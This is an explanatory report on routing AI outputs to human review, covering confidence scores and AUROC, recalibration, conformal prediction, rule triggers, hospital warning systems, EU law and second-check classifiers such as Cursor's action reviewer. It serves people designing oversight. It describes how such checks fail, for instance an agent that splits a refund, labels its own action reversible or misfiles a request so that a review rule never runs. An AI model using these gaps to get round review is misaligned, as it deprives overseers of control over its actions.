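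In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with one stating that there was insufficient information. Of the models tested, GPT-4o chose that option most often, but in only 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19.2%.

A trigger based on abstention would have favoured GPT-4o, but one based on stated confidence would have favoured GPT-5. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers in this experiment had a stated confidence above 80%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and almost all for Mistral-7B, a small open model. On the original questions, the shares were about 20%, 83% and 99%. However, GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only about 81%, so an 80% threshold would probably also have sent many of its correct answers to review.

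### Evidence that self-assessment can work

Other tests have found that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones much better. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of patients whose memory problems suggested either Alzheimer's disease or depression, and varied how strong, complete and consistent the evidence was. Nazzal gave each description to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, in three formats. The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876.

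The model's confidence also rose as the evidence became clearer and fell by about five points when information was missing. It remained about five points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence. The model was underconfident, as its average confidence of 78.4% was lower than its accuracy.

The AUROC rests on only seven errors. They came from two of the 15 kinds of case, and each kind had three patient descriptions, so at most six patients were involved. Five of the errors were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs of depression. In those cases, the model was right 44% of the time, but its average confidence was 73%. Conflicting evidence did not lower its confidence the way missing evidence did. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would learn that the model was cautious but miss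 the patients for whom it was overconfident.

Nazzal repeated the test with other models and found an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. A designer whose model makes no errors on the test needs harder test cases.

More recent models can also rank their judgements well by confidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 tasks in simulated buildings, such as finding and eating bread, with occasional disruptions such as a dropped object. The models were generally overconfident, but their confidence separated right from wrong judgements better than chance at every stage. For judgements of finished tasks, AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, well above those Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code.

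The models did worse at judging whether their latest action had changed anything, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.83. One model picked up a mop, lost it to a disruption and reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. Yang and colleagues mixed very simple tasks with complex ones, which may have raised some of the figures. A model can score well on such a mix by being more confident on easy tasks, without recognising its errors on hard ones.

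The strongest result in real work comes from Munim and colleagues' system, which reads handwritten land registers for government offices in Bangladesh. Language models assign a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that they produce. The system uses the lowest token probability in each field instead of the model's stated confidence. A page gets a quick check if this value is at least 0.99 for every field, and a full review otherwise.

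On about 5,100 index pages from villages that the model had not seen in training, this rule sent 97.2% of the wrong pages to full review. Of the 2,702 pages that would have had only a quick check, 19 were wrong. The AUROC was 0.946. The rule also sent nearly half of all pages to full review, and in five of the 15 villages more than 1% of the pages it passed were wrong. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that pass.

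### Why the results differ

How well a model's output probabilities reveal an error depends partly on the kind of error. A misread digit in a land register is a local mistake, and the model often assigns that digit a low probability because another digit looks similar. But a coding agent that has misunderstood the problem can write each line of the wrong fix with high probability. This would explain why the overall probability of the output was the weakest of the signals compared in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks.

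The choice of cases matters too. Nazzal deliberately varied the strength of the evidence, so the difficulty of each case was visible in its description. Kaddour and colleagues used tasks that were nearly all hard, which left fewer obvious differences in difficulty for a model to detect.

Greater accuracy also does not guarantee better self-assessment. In Nazzal's comparison, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873), although there were so few errors that the order could easily change. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the larger model in a family was not always better at judging its progress. Buying a more capable model may therefore reduce errors without making the remaining ones easier to find.

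The way a model's confidence is measured can matter as much as the model. In the land registers, using the first token's probability instead of the lowest token probability cut the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.525, because the misread digit was often not the first one. Nazzal's model was about three points less confident when the options had names instead of letters. More information can help or hurt. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average, but their calibration improved when they had more information. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors ranked tasks no better after seeing the finished fix. A published AUROC is therefore a weak guide to what a designer will find with a different task, model or prompt.

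### What a confidence trigger would catch

Suppose the service with 10,000 cases and 300 errors a month has a confidence trigger that flags 1,000 cases, and that 72% of its wrong outputs carry high confidence, the share found under standard review in Kaddour and colleagues' test. The trigger catches 84 errors and misses 216. Choosing 1,000 cases at random would catch about 30, so the trigger finds nearly three times as many errors for the same amount of reading.

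The figure of 1,000 flags is an optimistic assumption. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 84 errors with 1,000 flags would require an AUROC of about 0.70. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.58 after the work. At that level, 1,000 flags would catch about 47 errors, and catching 84 would require nearly 2,000 flags. The 72% share comes from coding tasks that mostly failed, and it might be higher or lower for a refund service. The service could get both figures from its own test.

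Even on the generous assumption, the capture rate is 28%. Asking the model to look for bugs, or the equivalent for refunds, might reduce the share of errors the model makes with high confidence to 45%, which would leave 135 errors unflagged. But it could also lower the model's confidence in correct outputs and push the review load well above 1,000.

The signal is worth collecting because it takes little effort and can direct reviewers to errors they would otherwise miss, but it isn't enough on its own. The service's reviewers can read 1,500 cases a month, so they have room for another 500. Adding the cases with the next-lowest confidence scores would catch some more errors, but many of the 216 remaining errors are among the cases with the highest scores, and finding those requires a trigger that doesn't use the model's confidence.

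## Correcting a model's self-assessment with outside results

A doctor whose chart audit shows that a certain kind of hunch is usually wrong can learn to trust such hunches less. An organisation can correct a model's confidence in a similar way, by collecting the outcomes of past cases and comparing them with the model's scores. This is informed self-assessment applied to a machine, but the organisation does most of the interpreting. In Sargeant and colleagues' account, clinicians interpret the outside information themselves.

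### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each confidence level the model states with the success rate observed at that level. Suppose the model used only four confidence levels in the earlier test of 3,000 cases, which contained 90 errors.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong outputs | Recalibrated confidence | Place in review queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 14 | 86.0% | 1 |
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 92.0% | 2 |
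| 95% | 900 | 24 | 97.3% | 3 |
| 99% | 1,800 | 36 | 98.0% | 4 |

Recalibration changes every confidence figure but keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not help reviewers find errors that the model scored with high confidence. The 300 lowest-scoring cases contain 30 of the 90 errors before and after recalibration, and the largest group of errors is still at the back of the queue.

Recalibration does help a designer decide where to put the cutoff. In the earlier example with $10 reviews and $500 errors, a case was worth reviewing if its probability of being right was below 97%. Recalibrating the model's stated scores would cut the number of cases sent to review from 1,200 to 300. But the 97.3% figure is based on only 24 errors and could be off by about a percentage point either way, so the service would want more data before dropping 900 reviews.

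When scores take many values, designers usually fit a smooth curve. Platt scaling converts each confidence to log-odds, multiplies it by one number, adds another and converts it back, using the two numbers that best fit the known outcomes. Temperature scaling uses a single number, which pulls overconfident scores towards the middle. On one set of medical exam questions, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a correction that compressed confidences between 50% and 100% into the range 50% to 62% without changing their order.

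In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling with a separate curve for each subject area made the probabilities of four untrained models much more accurate, but no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's predictions to 0.01, but the ranking of those predictions stayed close to chance.

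Human review helps more when a model's least confident decisions are the ones most likely to be wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models decide whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text, half of them harmful. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. Hu then calculated the error rate that would remain if people took over each model's least confident half of the decisions. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main comparison, so a buyer who compared calibration alone would have chosen it, but its error rate fell only from 32% to 25%.

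Improving the ranking requires new information. A designer can, for example, recalibrate each kind of case separately. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, a separate curve for the least reliable kind of verdict would lower its average confidence from about 80% to about 34% and move many of those cases to the front of the queue. Combining several models can also improve the ranking. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), five separately fine-tuned copies of a model together ranked answers better than the original did, whereas temperature scaling made no difference.

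### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can also improve the ranking, because it changes what the score depends on. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on categories absent from the training. The correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Some of that gain may come from a change in method, since the researchers asked for the earlier predictions in words but read the later ones from the models' internal activity.

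The trained predictions tracked accuracy only on questions similar to the training material. On less familiar questions they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was trained on material that included easy addition and harder multiplication. On easy multiplication, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics not covered in training, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94.

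Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy if the model's consistent answers are usually right, but it fails when the model chooses the same wrong answer every time. On many medical questions Qwen's accuracy was close to zero, yet its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options, and was often far higher. A refund model that always misreads the same rule would have the same problem. Training on outcomes could expose the misreading if the training cases included refunds under that rule, so the service would need new examples whenever it took on a new kind of case.

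Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without reasoning first, and larger ones may do better. They argue that some limit is likely in any case, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may look the same internally. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) raises the concern that people may trust a model more readily once its confidence is well calibrated, so its remaining errors on unfamiliar cases could do more harm.

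### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps the model's scores and uses past cases to set a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to "approve" and "refuse" for each refund request, and the service has the right decisions for 99 past requests that were not used to train the model.

1. For each past request, subtract the probability of the right decision from 1. The result is large when the model was confidently wrong.
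2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new request, do the same subtraction for both decisions and keep any with a result of 0.70 or less. These are the decisions with a probability of at least 30%.
4. If exactly one decision remains, act on it. Otherwise, send the request to a person.

A request with a 95% probability of approval keeps only "approve" and goes through. At 60%, both decisions remain and a person chooses.

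The method guarantees that the decisions kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the sorted order, and 90 of those places are within the threshold. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. A worse model will tend to leave more requests undecided, which takes more review time but does not break the guarantee.

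The 90%, known as the coverage, is an average over all cases, so it may give little protection against a rare and serious error. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a model that predicted whether lung cancer patients would die within two years. A patient went without review if the method left "survive" as the only outcome. Of the 123 patients, 28 had died. At first the method sent every patient to review. After the researchers recalibrated the scores to match the actual death rate, it sent only 42.5% of patients to review, but 39% of those who died went without review. Coverage barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%.

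The problem would be even worse for the hypothetical refund service. If it used conformal prediction to label each output "right" or "wrong", it could label every output "right" and still be correct for 97% of them. This would meet a 90% guarantee, even though every wrong output went out without review.

Setting a separate threshold for each outcome can limit the share of deaths, or of wrong outputs, that the system releases without review. In Li and colleagues' test, this cut the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients went to review, largely because there were so few deaths to learn from. To release at most 10% of wrong outputs, the method needs at least nine known wrong outputs, and with fewer it sends every case to a person. A 1% limit requires 99, which for this service again means about 3,300 cases with known outcomes.

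### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The guarantee can fail even if the cases and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, varying only the numerical precision of the calculations and the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. On a hard set of questions with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold. When they differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and was 50.8% for the worst mismatch. A supplier might change such settings to save memory without its customers knowing. Calculating a threshold for every setting and using the most conservative one restored coverage in nearly all tests, but it ruled out fewer answers, which would mean more review.

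Changes in the cases can do more damage. In *The dashboard says "perfect"*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise attacks in one year's network traffic and ran it on another year's. Coverage for their baseline model fell from 90% to between 14.5% and 38.0%. Attackers had changed their tools, and some of the new attacks looked like ordinary traffic from the earlier year.

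Confidence scores did not reveal this. One version of the software labelled all traffic harmless, and a common method of estimating accuracy from confidence put its accuracy at 100%, when it was actually 28.5% in one direction and 44.9% in the other. The share of cases that the conformal method left undecided was a better signal. It correctly triggered an alarm in all 12 trials without using any known outcomes.

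Such an alarm may not show how serious the change is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the tests barely indicated which tasks would lose the most coverage. A service that gets such an alarm should therefore review more cases until it has new outcomes.

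### A threshold that works

A score threshold can work well for deciding which cases need human review when it is based on known outcomes and the new cases are similar. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that sorts scientific peer reviews into human-written, human-written but polished by a language model, and entirely model-written. The classifier compares the points in each review with those AI models make about the same paper, so its score uses information from outside the review. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong.

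With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier handled 79% of the reviews alone, with 94.7% accuracy, and left 21% for people. Judging by its results for each class, its accuracy without a threshold was about 88%, so the threshold sent roughly two-thirds of its errors to a person. Choosing the same number of reviews at random would have sent about a fifth of the errors.

The share of fully AI-written reviews that the classifier identified fell from 91% to 67% when the reviews came from AI models that were not in its training data, and to 65% when the prompts were new as well. It tended to class the ones it missed as human reviews with AI polish, which at least avoids false accusations. A conference that relied on the 94.7% figure would have to measure it again as reviewers switched to newer models.

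### Getting the outcomes

Outcomes often arrive late or not at all. Li and colleagues had to wait two years to know whether a prediction was right, and could use only 123 of 211 patients because the others lacked either complete data or a known outcome. Ahmed and colleagues note that in network security, the truth may become clear only after a costly investigation.

Known outcomes come mainly from cases that somebody reviewed. In the hypothetical service, reviewers can learn the outcomes of the 1,500 flagged cases, but the 8,500 unflagged cases contain another 120 errors. If customers report 20 of those and the service counts the rest as correct, its unflagged cases will appear to be 99.8% right when the true figure is 98.6%. Recalibrating on those figures would raise the scores of the cases where errors go unnoticed, and might lead the service to review even fewer of them. The service can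 avoid this by checking a random sample of unflagged cases.

Li and colleagues used three separate groups of patients, one to correct the scores, one to set the threshold and one to measure the results, because using the same outcomes twice can make a method look better than it is. There were only 28 deaths to divide among the groups, so a larger group for setting the threshold left fewer patients for checking whether it worked.

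The service has to repeat both the original test and the correction when the model, its instructions or the mix of cases changes, and it should review more cases until it has done so.

### What a corrected score may decide

A low corrected score is a good reason to send a case to review, but a high corrected score alone should not remove a case that another trigger has flagged.

The corrected score is the success rate for a group of cases, so it may not apply to the ones that another check flags. In the table above, 98% is the success rate across all 1,800 cases with the highest stated confidence. Suppose a check against payment records flags 40 of them, and 20 turn out to be wrong. The success rate for those 40 is 50%, not 98%. If a high score could cancel a flag, the service would release 20 errors that the records check had caught.

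The rule adds work, because reviewers must also read the 20 cases that were right. If a trigger raises too many false alarms, the designer can study the outcomes of the cases it flagged and narrow the trigger itself. If those outcomes show that flagged cases with high scores are almost always right, a person would have reason to change the rule for that trigger and test it again later. Sorting the review queue by confidence also needs care, because the most confident cases will go unreviewed if they are placed last and reviewers never reach the end of the queue.

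## Rules that send a case to review whatever the model says

A rule can send a case to a person because of what the case involves, however confident the model is. A refund service might hold every payment to a new bank account, and a hospital might have a pharmacist read every prescription for a pregnant patient. Such rules can catch mistakes whether or not the model is confident, provided that the facts they check don't come from the model.

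### Facts that can trigger a review

| Fact about the case | Example of a rule | Independent source | How the model can end up supplying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the possible harm | Refund above $500 | Payment system | It splits one refund into two smaller ones |
| Reversibility | Any deletion or outside transfer | Staff's list of irreversible actions | It labels its own action reversible |
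| Scope | Request not on the approved list | The form the customer chose | It sorts the request into an approved type |
| Listed class | Patient under 18 or pregnant | Patient record | It extracts the class from written notes |
| Missing information | No recent kidney test | Laboratory system | It fills the gap with a guess |
| Rarity | Few past cases of this kind | Log of cases and outcomes | It decides which kind the case is |

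Harm and reversibility need separate rules. A service can often recover a $2,000 refund sent to the wrong card, but it can't take back a patient's address once a stranger has read it. Staff who know the consequences of each action should sort the actions in advance, because a model told to ask before doing anything irreversible still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Staff also need to consider what else the agent can reach, since a deletion is reversible only if the agent can't delete the backup too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure, and notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

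A scope rule is safer if it lists what the system may handle rather than what it may not, because a request nobody thought of then goes to a person by default. Utah's list of approved drugs for an AI prescriber works this way. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing an agent's permitted actions and review checkpoints into a specification that separate software enforces, so that the limits don't rely on the agent's self-restraint. Such limits don't prevent mistakes in the work the agent is allowed to do.

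The check for missing information should run on the record before the model starts work, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that models often answer when they should report insufficient information. A blank must also trigger review. Otherwise, a rule that flags blood pressure below 90 would pass a patient as normal when nobody has measured it. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff respond to deteriorating patients and found that unrecorded vital signs were one of the obstacles to responding.

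To judge how rare a case is, the service can count earlier cases of the same kind with known outcomes. If a model has made no errors in *n* such cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 cases and 1% after 300. The designer should define a kind of case by a few recorded fields, such as product and country, because with too many fields, few cases would have earlier ones of the same kind.

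### Tracing each fact to its source

The flaw in a rule most likely to go unnoticed is that its input comes from the model, which may happen through several steps. For example, an agent might write a note in a customer's file on Monday, and a rule might use that note on Tuesday as part of the official record. A model that sorts incoming requests also determines which rules are applied to them. If it files a complaint about an injury under "delivery problems", the rule for injuries never runs.

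A review rule can safely use some of what the model wrote. A payment limit should apply to the amount in the payment instruction, because the bank will send that amount whoever entered it. But a rule that depends on the correct amount needs the order record, because the instruction doesn't show what the amount should have been.

Designers can test whether a review rule depends on the model by planting errors. In a copy of the system, they replace the model's output with one that is wrong in a way that matters to the rule, such as an adult's age when the case involves a child, and check that the case still goes to review.

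Some facts appear only in free text, such as a customer's email mentioning that a heater caught fire. The service can ask about injuries and fires on its form, or search messages for words such as "burn" and "smoke". A word search will flag some harmless messages, such as those from people who bought a smoke alarm, but it doesn't rely on the model's reading of the message.

### Choosing rules by expected harm

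Almost any fact about a case can become a rule, so a designer needs a way to choose which ones to use. The designer starts by listing possible harms, drawing on past incidents, complaints and the staff who used to do the job. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that unless engineers classify failures systematically, they write tests only for the ones they happen to think of. The same applies to rules, and their classification of 15 failure types could help designers think of harms they would otherwise miss.

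For each class of case, the designer then estimates four quantities: the error rate *p*, from known outcomes; the cost *L* of an unreviewed error; the cost *c* of a review, including any harm from the delay; and the share *d* of errors that a reviewer would catch and correct. A review prevents harm worth *p × d × L* on average, so a rule is worthwhile if this exceeds *c*. This is the earlier calculation for financial documents, with the measured error rate of a class in place of the model's confidence in a case.

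Suppose the service handles 8,000 ordinary refunds a month and 400 payments to bank accounts customers have just added, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see.

| | Ordinary refunds | Payments to new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 8,000 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2.5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Cost of an unreviewed error | $40 | $900 |
| Expected harm per case | $1 | $45 |
| Harm prevented by a review | $0.80 | $36 |
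| Cost of a review | $10 | $10 |
| Decision | No rule | Review every case |

Reviewing all the ordinary refunds would cost $80,000 a month and prevent $6,400 of harm. Reviewing the payments to new accounts would cost $4,000 and prevent $14,400. The second rule sends only 20 of the service's 300 errors to review, a capture rate of under 7%, but those 20 would cause more than twice as much harm as the 200 errors among ordinary refunds. A designer who compared triggers by capture rate alone would undervalue this rule.

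The estimates are rough, so it helps to work out how large an error in them would change the decision. Reviewing payments to new accounts is worthwhile at any error rate above 1.4%. With 20 errors in 400 cases, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%, so the rule holds. Reviewing ordinary refunds would be worthwhile only at an error rate above 31%.

Few services could collect enough evidence to justify skipping review for the most serious errors. If an error costs $100,000, review is worthwhile at any error rate above one in 8,000, and the service would need about 24,000 error-free cases to show that the model's error rate is lower than that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise describes a minimum set of required approvals that stays in place permanently, even as an agent earns more freedom elsewhere.

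### Vital signs that summon a team

Hospitals have tested such rules on a large scale. Patients on ordinary wards often show abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure before their hearts stop, but the staff looking after them may not realise how ill they are. In the mid-1990s, hospitals began giving ward staff fixed criteria for calling an emergency team that applied whether or not the clinician in charge was worried.

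*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. The criteria for calling the team included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36, a systolic blood pressure below 90 and a sudden drop in consciousness. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried for any other reason. Those 12 hospitals trained their staff for four months and printed the criteria on posters and identity badges. The researchers then measured outcomes for six months.

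Hospitals with the new team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The team had received a call for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care.

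The trial could not show whether the teams work. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, explain that the researchers had expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction in harm. They would have needed more than 100 hospitals, because the events were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals. Each hospital was also responsible for keeping its staff aware of the criteria after the training, and no one checked how well it did so.

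Later reviews disagree, mainly because they rely on different kinds of study. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, drew on four randomised trials with 455,226 participants and found that warning systems and response teams may make little or no difference to deaths, though the evidence was of low certainty. AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, written for the US government's healthcare research agency, concluded that they may greatly reduce deaths, but rated the evidence as weak and found no randomised trials that met its criteria. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined, so a hospital that looked only at its own figures might have credited its new team with the improvement.

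Many hospitals now add up points for abnormal vital signs instead of setting a separate limit for each. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews of these early-warning scores. NEWS, a widely used British score, had an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting which emergency patients would die within 24 hours, better than most of the model confidence scores described earlier. However, the effect of using such scores on patients' outcomes remained uncertain. Identifying the right patients doesn't help them if the response is late, ineffective or never comes.

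### When a busy person has to act on the rule

*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital warning tools, includes a randomised trial of 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The trial's alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not improve outcomes.

*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened after high scores in a respiratory unit in Nottingham, England. Over six months, 8,971 sets of observations taken outside office hours reached the threshold for an urgent medical review, but only 6.5% led to one. Not every missing review was a mistake, because nurses could overrule a score, for example if the patient already had a treatment plan, and one patient could score high many times in a row. Acting on every high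 score would have meant about 49 reviews a day instead of three.

The nurses' choices seem to have been sensible overall. Of the patients who had at least one urgent review, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of those who had none, which suggests the sickest patients were more likely to get a review. But Gonem and colleagues could not rule out that some patients who died without a review should have had one.

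A rule that a busy person must act on can fail in the same way as self-assessment. A patient's measurements cross the threshold, but someone at the bedside then decides whether the patient needs help, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace. Holmes, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, make a similar point about hospitals that rely on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm.

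One system notifies the response team automatically. In the original comparison of two British wards before and after they adopted it, deaths fell from 8% to 6% and cardiac arrests from 0.7% to 0.09%. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, partly because the researchers include staff of the manufacturer, Philips. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated hospital deaths at 4.85% with the system and 4.99% without it.

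A more recent randomised trial, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, had a better result. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with a warning system based on nurses' records, compared with 0.95% in units without it. The software analysed notes as nurses wrote them, so a warning did not depend on a nurse deciding to call for help, although clinicians still had to respond to it.

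An AI service has an advantage over a ward here because its software can hold the action. The rule should put the case in a reviewer's queue and block the payment or prescription until the reviewer decides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* contrasts this kind of gate with an advisory review, where the action can go ahead even after a person records a rejection. If delay is dangerous, the service needs someone on call or a safe step to take in the meantime. If staff may overrule the rule, the system should log each override so that someone can later check what happened in those cases.

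### What EU law requires

The law requires some human involvement whatever the expected cost. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, but an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A dispute over a $40 refund would probably fall outside this rule.

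The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their outputs and stop them. These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has moved the date for such uses to 2 December 2027 but left the human-oversight duties unchanged. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real, so designers have longer to do much the same work.

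Neither law requires a person to read every case in advance, so a service could comply with both and still miss most of its errors. Under the data protection exceptions, a service can wait until a customer objects before involving a person, and the AI Act mostly does not specify which cases an overseer should look at.

### Errors that no rule anticipates

Rules catch only the kinds of error that somebody foresaw. According to the trial protocol *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, fewer than half of the patients in the earlier MERIT trial who needed urgent intensive care had met the calling criteria, so better compliance by staff would not have helped the rest.

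The Nottingham unit's score gives two points to any patient on extra oxygen, however much they need, which leaves a gap when a patient's need is growing. The nurses noticed these increases, and at similar oxygen levels an urgent review was about two to three times as likely if the patient's need had just risen. Of the 687 urgent reviews, 101 followed scores below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold or adding criteria would close some gaps but send more cases to review. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* reports 144 calls per 1,000 admissions at one hospital, over 16 times the rate in MERIT's team hospitals, and the number of calls per day rose by about a third between 2012 and 2014. Cases near the threshold may also be the least useful to review. In Nottingham, 38% of reviews at a score of exactly 5 changed the patient's treatment, compared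 with 57.6% of all reviews. Organisations tend to add a rule after each incident and seldom remove one, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading closely. Each rule should therefore have its own count of cases flagged and errors found, so that designers can see which rules to narrow.

Suppose the refund service runs the new-account rule alongside the earlier confidence trigger, which flagged 1,000 cases and caught 28% of errors. If the two flag cases independently, together they flag about 1,360 cases, close to the reviewers' limit of 1,500, and catch about 98 of the 300 errors. About 144 of the remaining 202 errors are ordinary refunds that the model got wrong with high confidence. Reviewing every ordinary refund would cost far more than the errors do.

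## Second checks by other models, records and tools

Having a person read every ordinary refund costs more than the errors do, but software can check all of them cheaply and send a person only those where it finds a problem. This second check compares the output with another source, such as a payment record or another model's answer, and triggers a review when the two don't match. The check can be wrong about a case it flags, because a person will decide it, but it has to flag wrong outputs much more often than right ones.

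### Records, tests and sources

The simplest second check compares the output with an outside record. When an agent reports that it has sent a refund, a short script can search the payment ledger and trigger a review if the refund is missing or the amount differs. In medicine, the record might be a patient's pharmacy history, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

Other checks run the output and look at the result. Software engineers run tests on new code, and a refund service could apply each refund to a copy of the customer's account and confirm that nobody gets back more than they paid. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, warns that tests inherit the assumptions of whoever wrote the code if the same process produces both. For example, a model that mistakenly uses a 60-day limit for returns will write a test that expects a refund on day 45.

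Source checking takes each claim in an output and looks for support in the document it came from. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe how their company's software does this for values that a model has extracted from forms and invoices. The software searches the document for the exact value, or for a close match if the formatting differs. It also looks for the value near an expected label such as "Amount Due", since a number on the page can still be the wrong one. Then it compares the fields with one another, for instance by checking that the items on an invoice add up to the total. If the main fields fail, the document goes to a person.

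No language model takes part in these steps, so a plausible invention is no more likely to pass than an implausible one. However, Răduță and colleagues give only illustrative figures, so it is unclear how many errors the method catches in practice. The method also suits numbers and names better than free text, because checking a claim such as "the customer accepted the fee" against an email requires interpreting meaning, usually with another model.

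Ghanem argues that fixed tools like these don't share a model's blind spots for the faults they cover, but that their weakness is limited coverage. A source check can confirm that a refund matches the price on the receipt, but it won't detect that the customer wasn't entitled to a refund.

### Other models as checkers

A different model can answer the same case without seeing the original answer, and a difference between the two answers triggers a review. Alternatively, it can grade the original output. Grading is often cheaper, but a convincing wrong answer may mislead the checker. In the web browser task described earlier, an assessor became more confident after seeing a tidy fix that turned out to be wrong.

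A model can also check actions before they take effect. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small classifier model that the coding tool Cursor uses to decide which of an agent's actions need the user's attention. The classifier compares the next action with what the user asked for. It can open the files involved, because a command to run a script may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the script contains. When it blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting the user.

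The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Cursor's engineers tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from their own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, because real ones were too rare. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the results were inconsistent, such as six allows and four blocks for the same action, the written policy was usually too vague.

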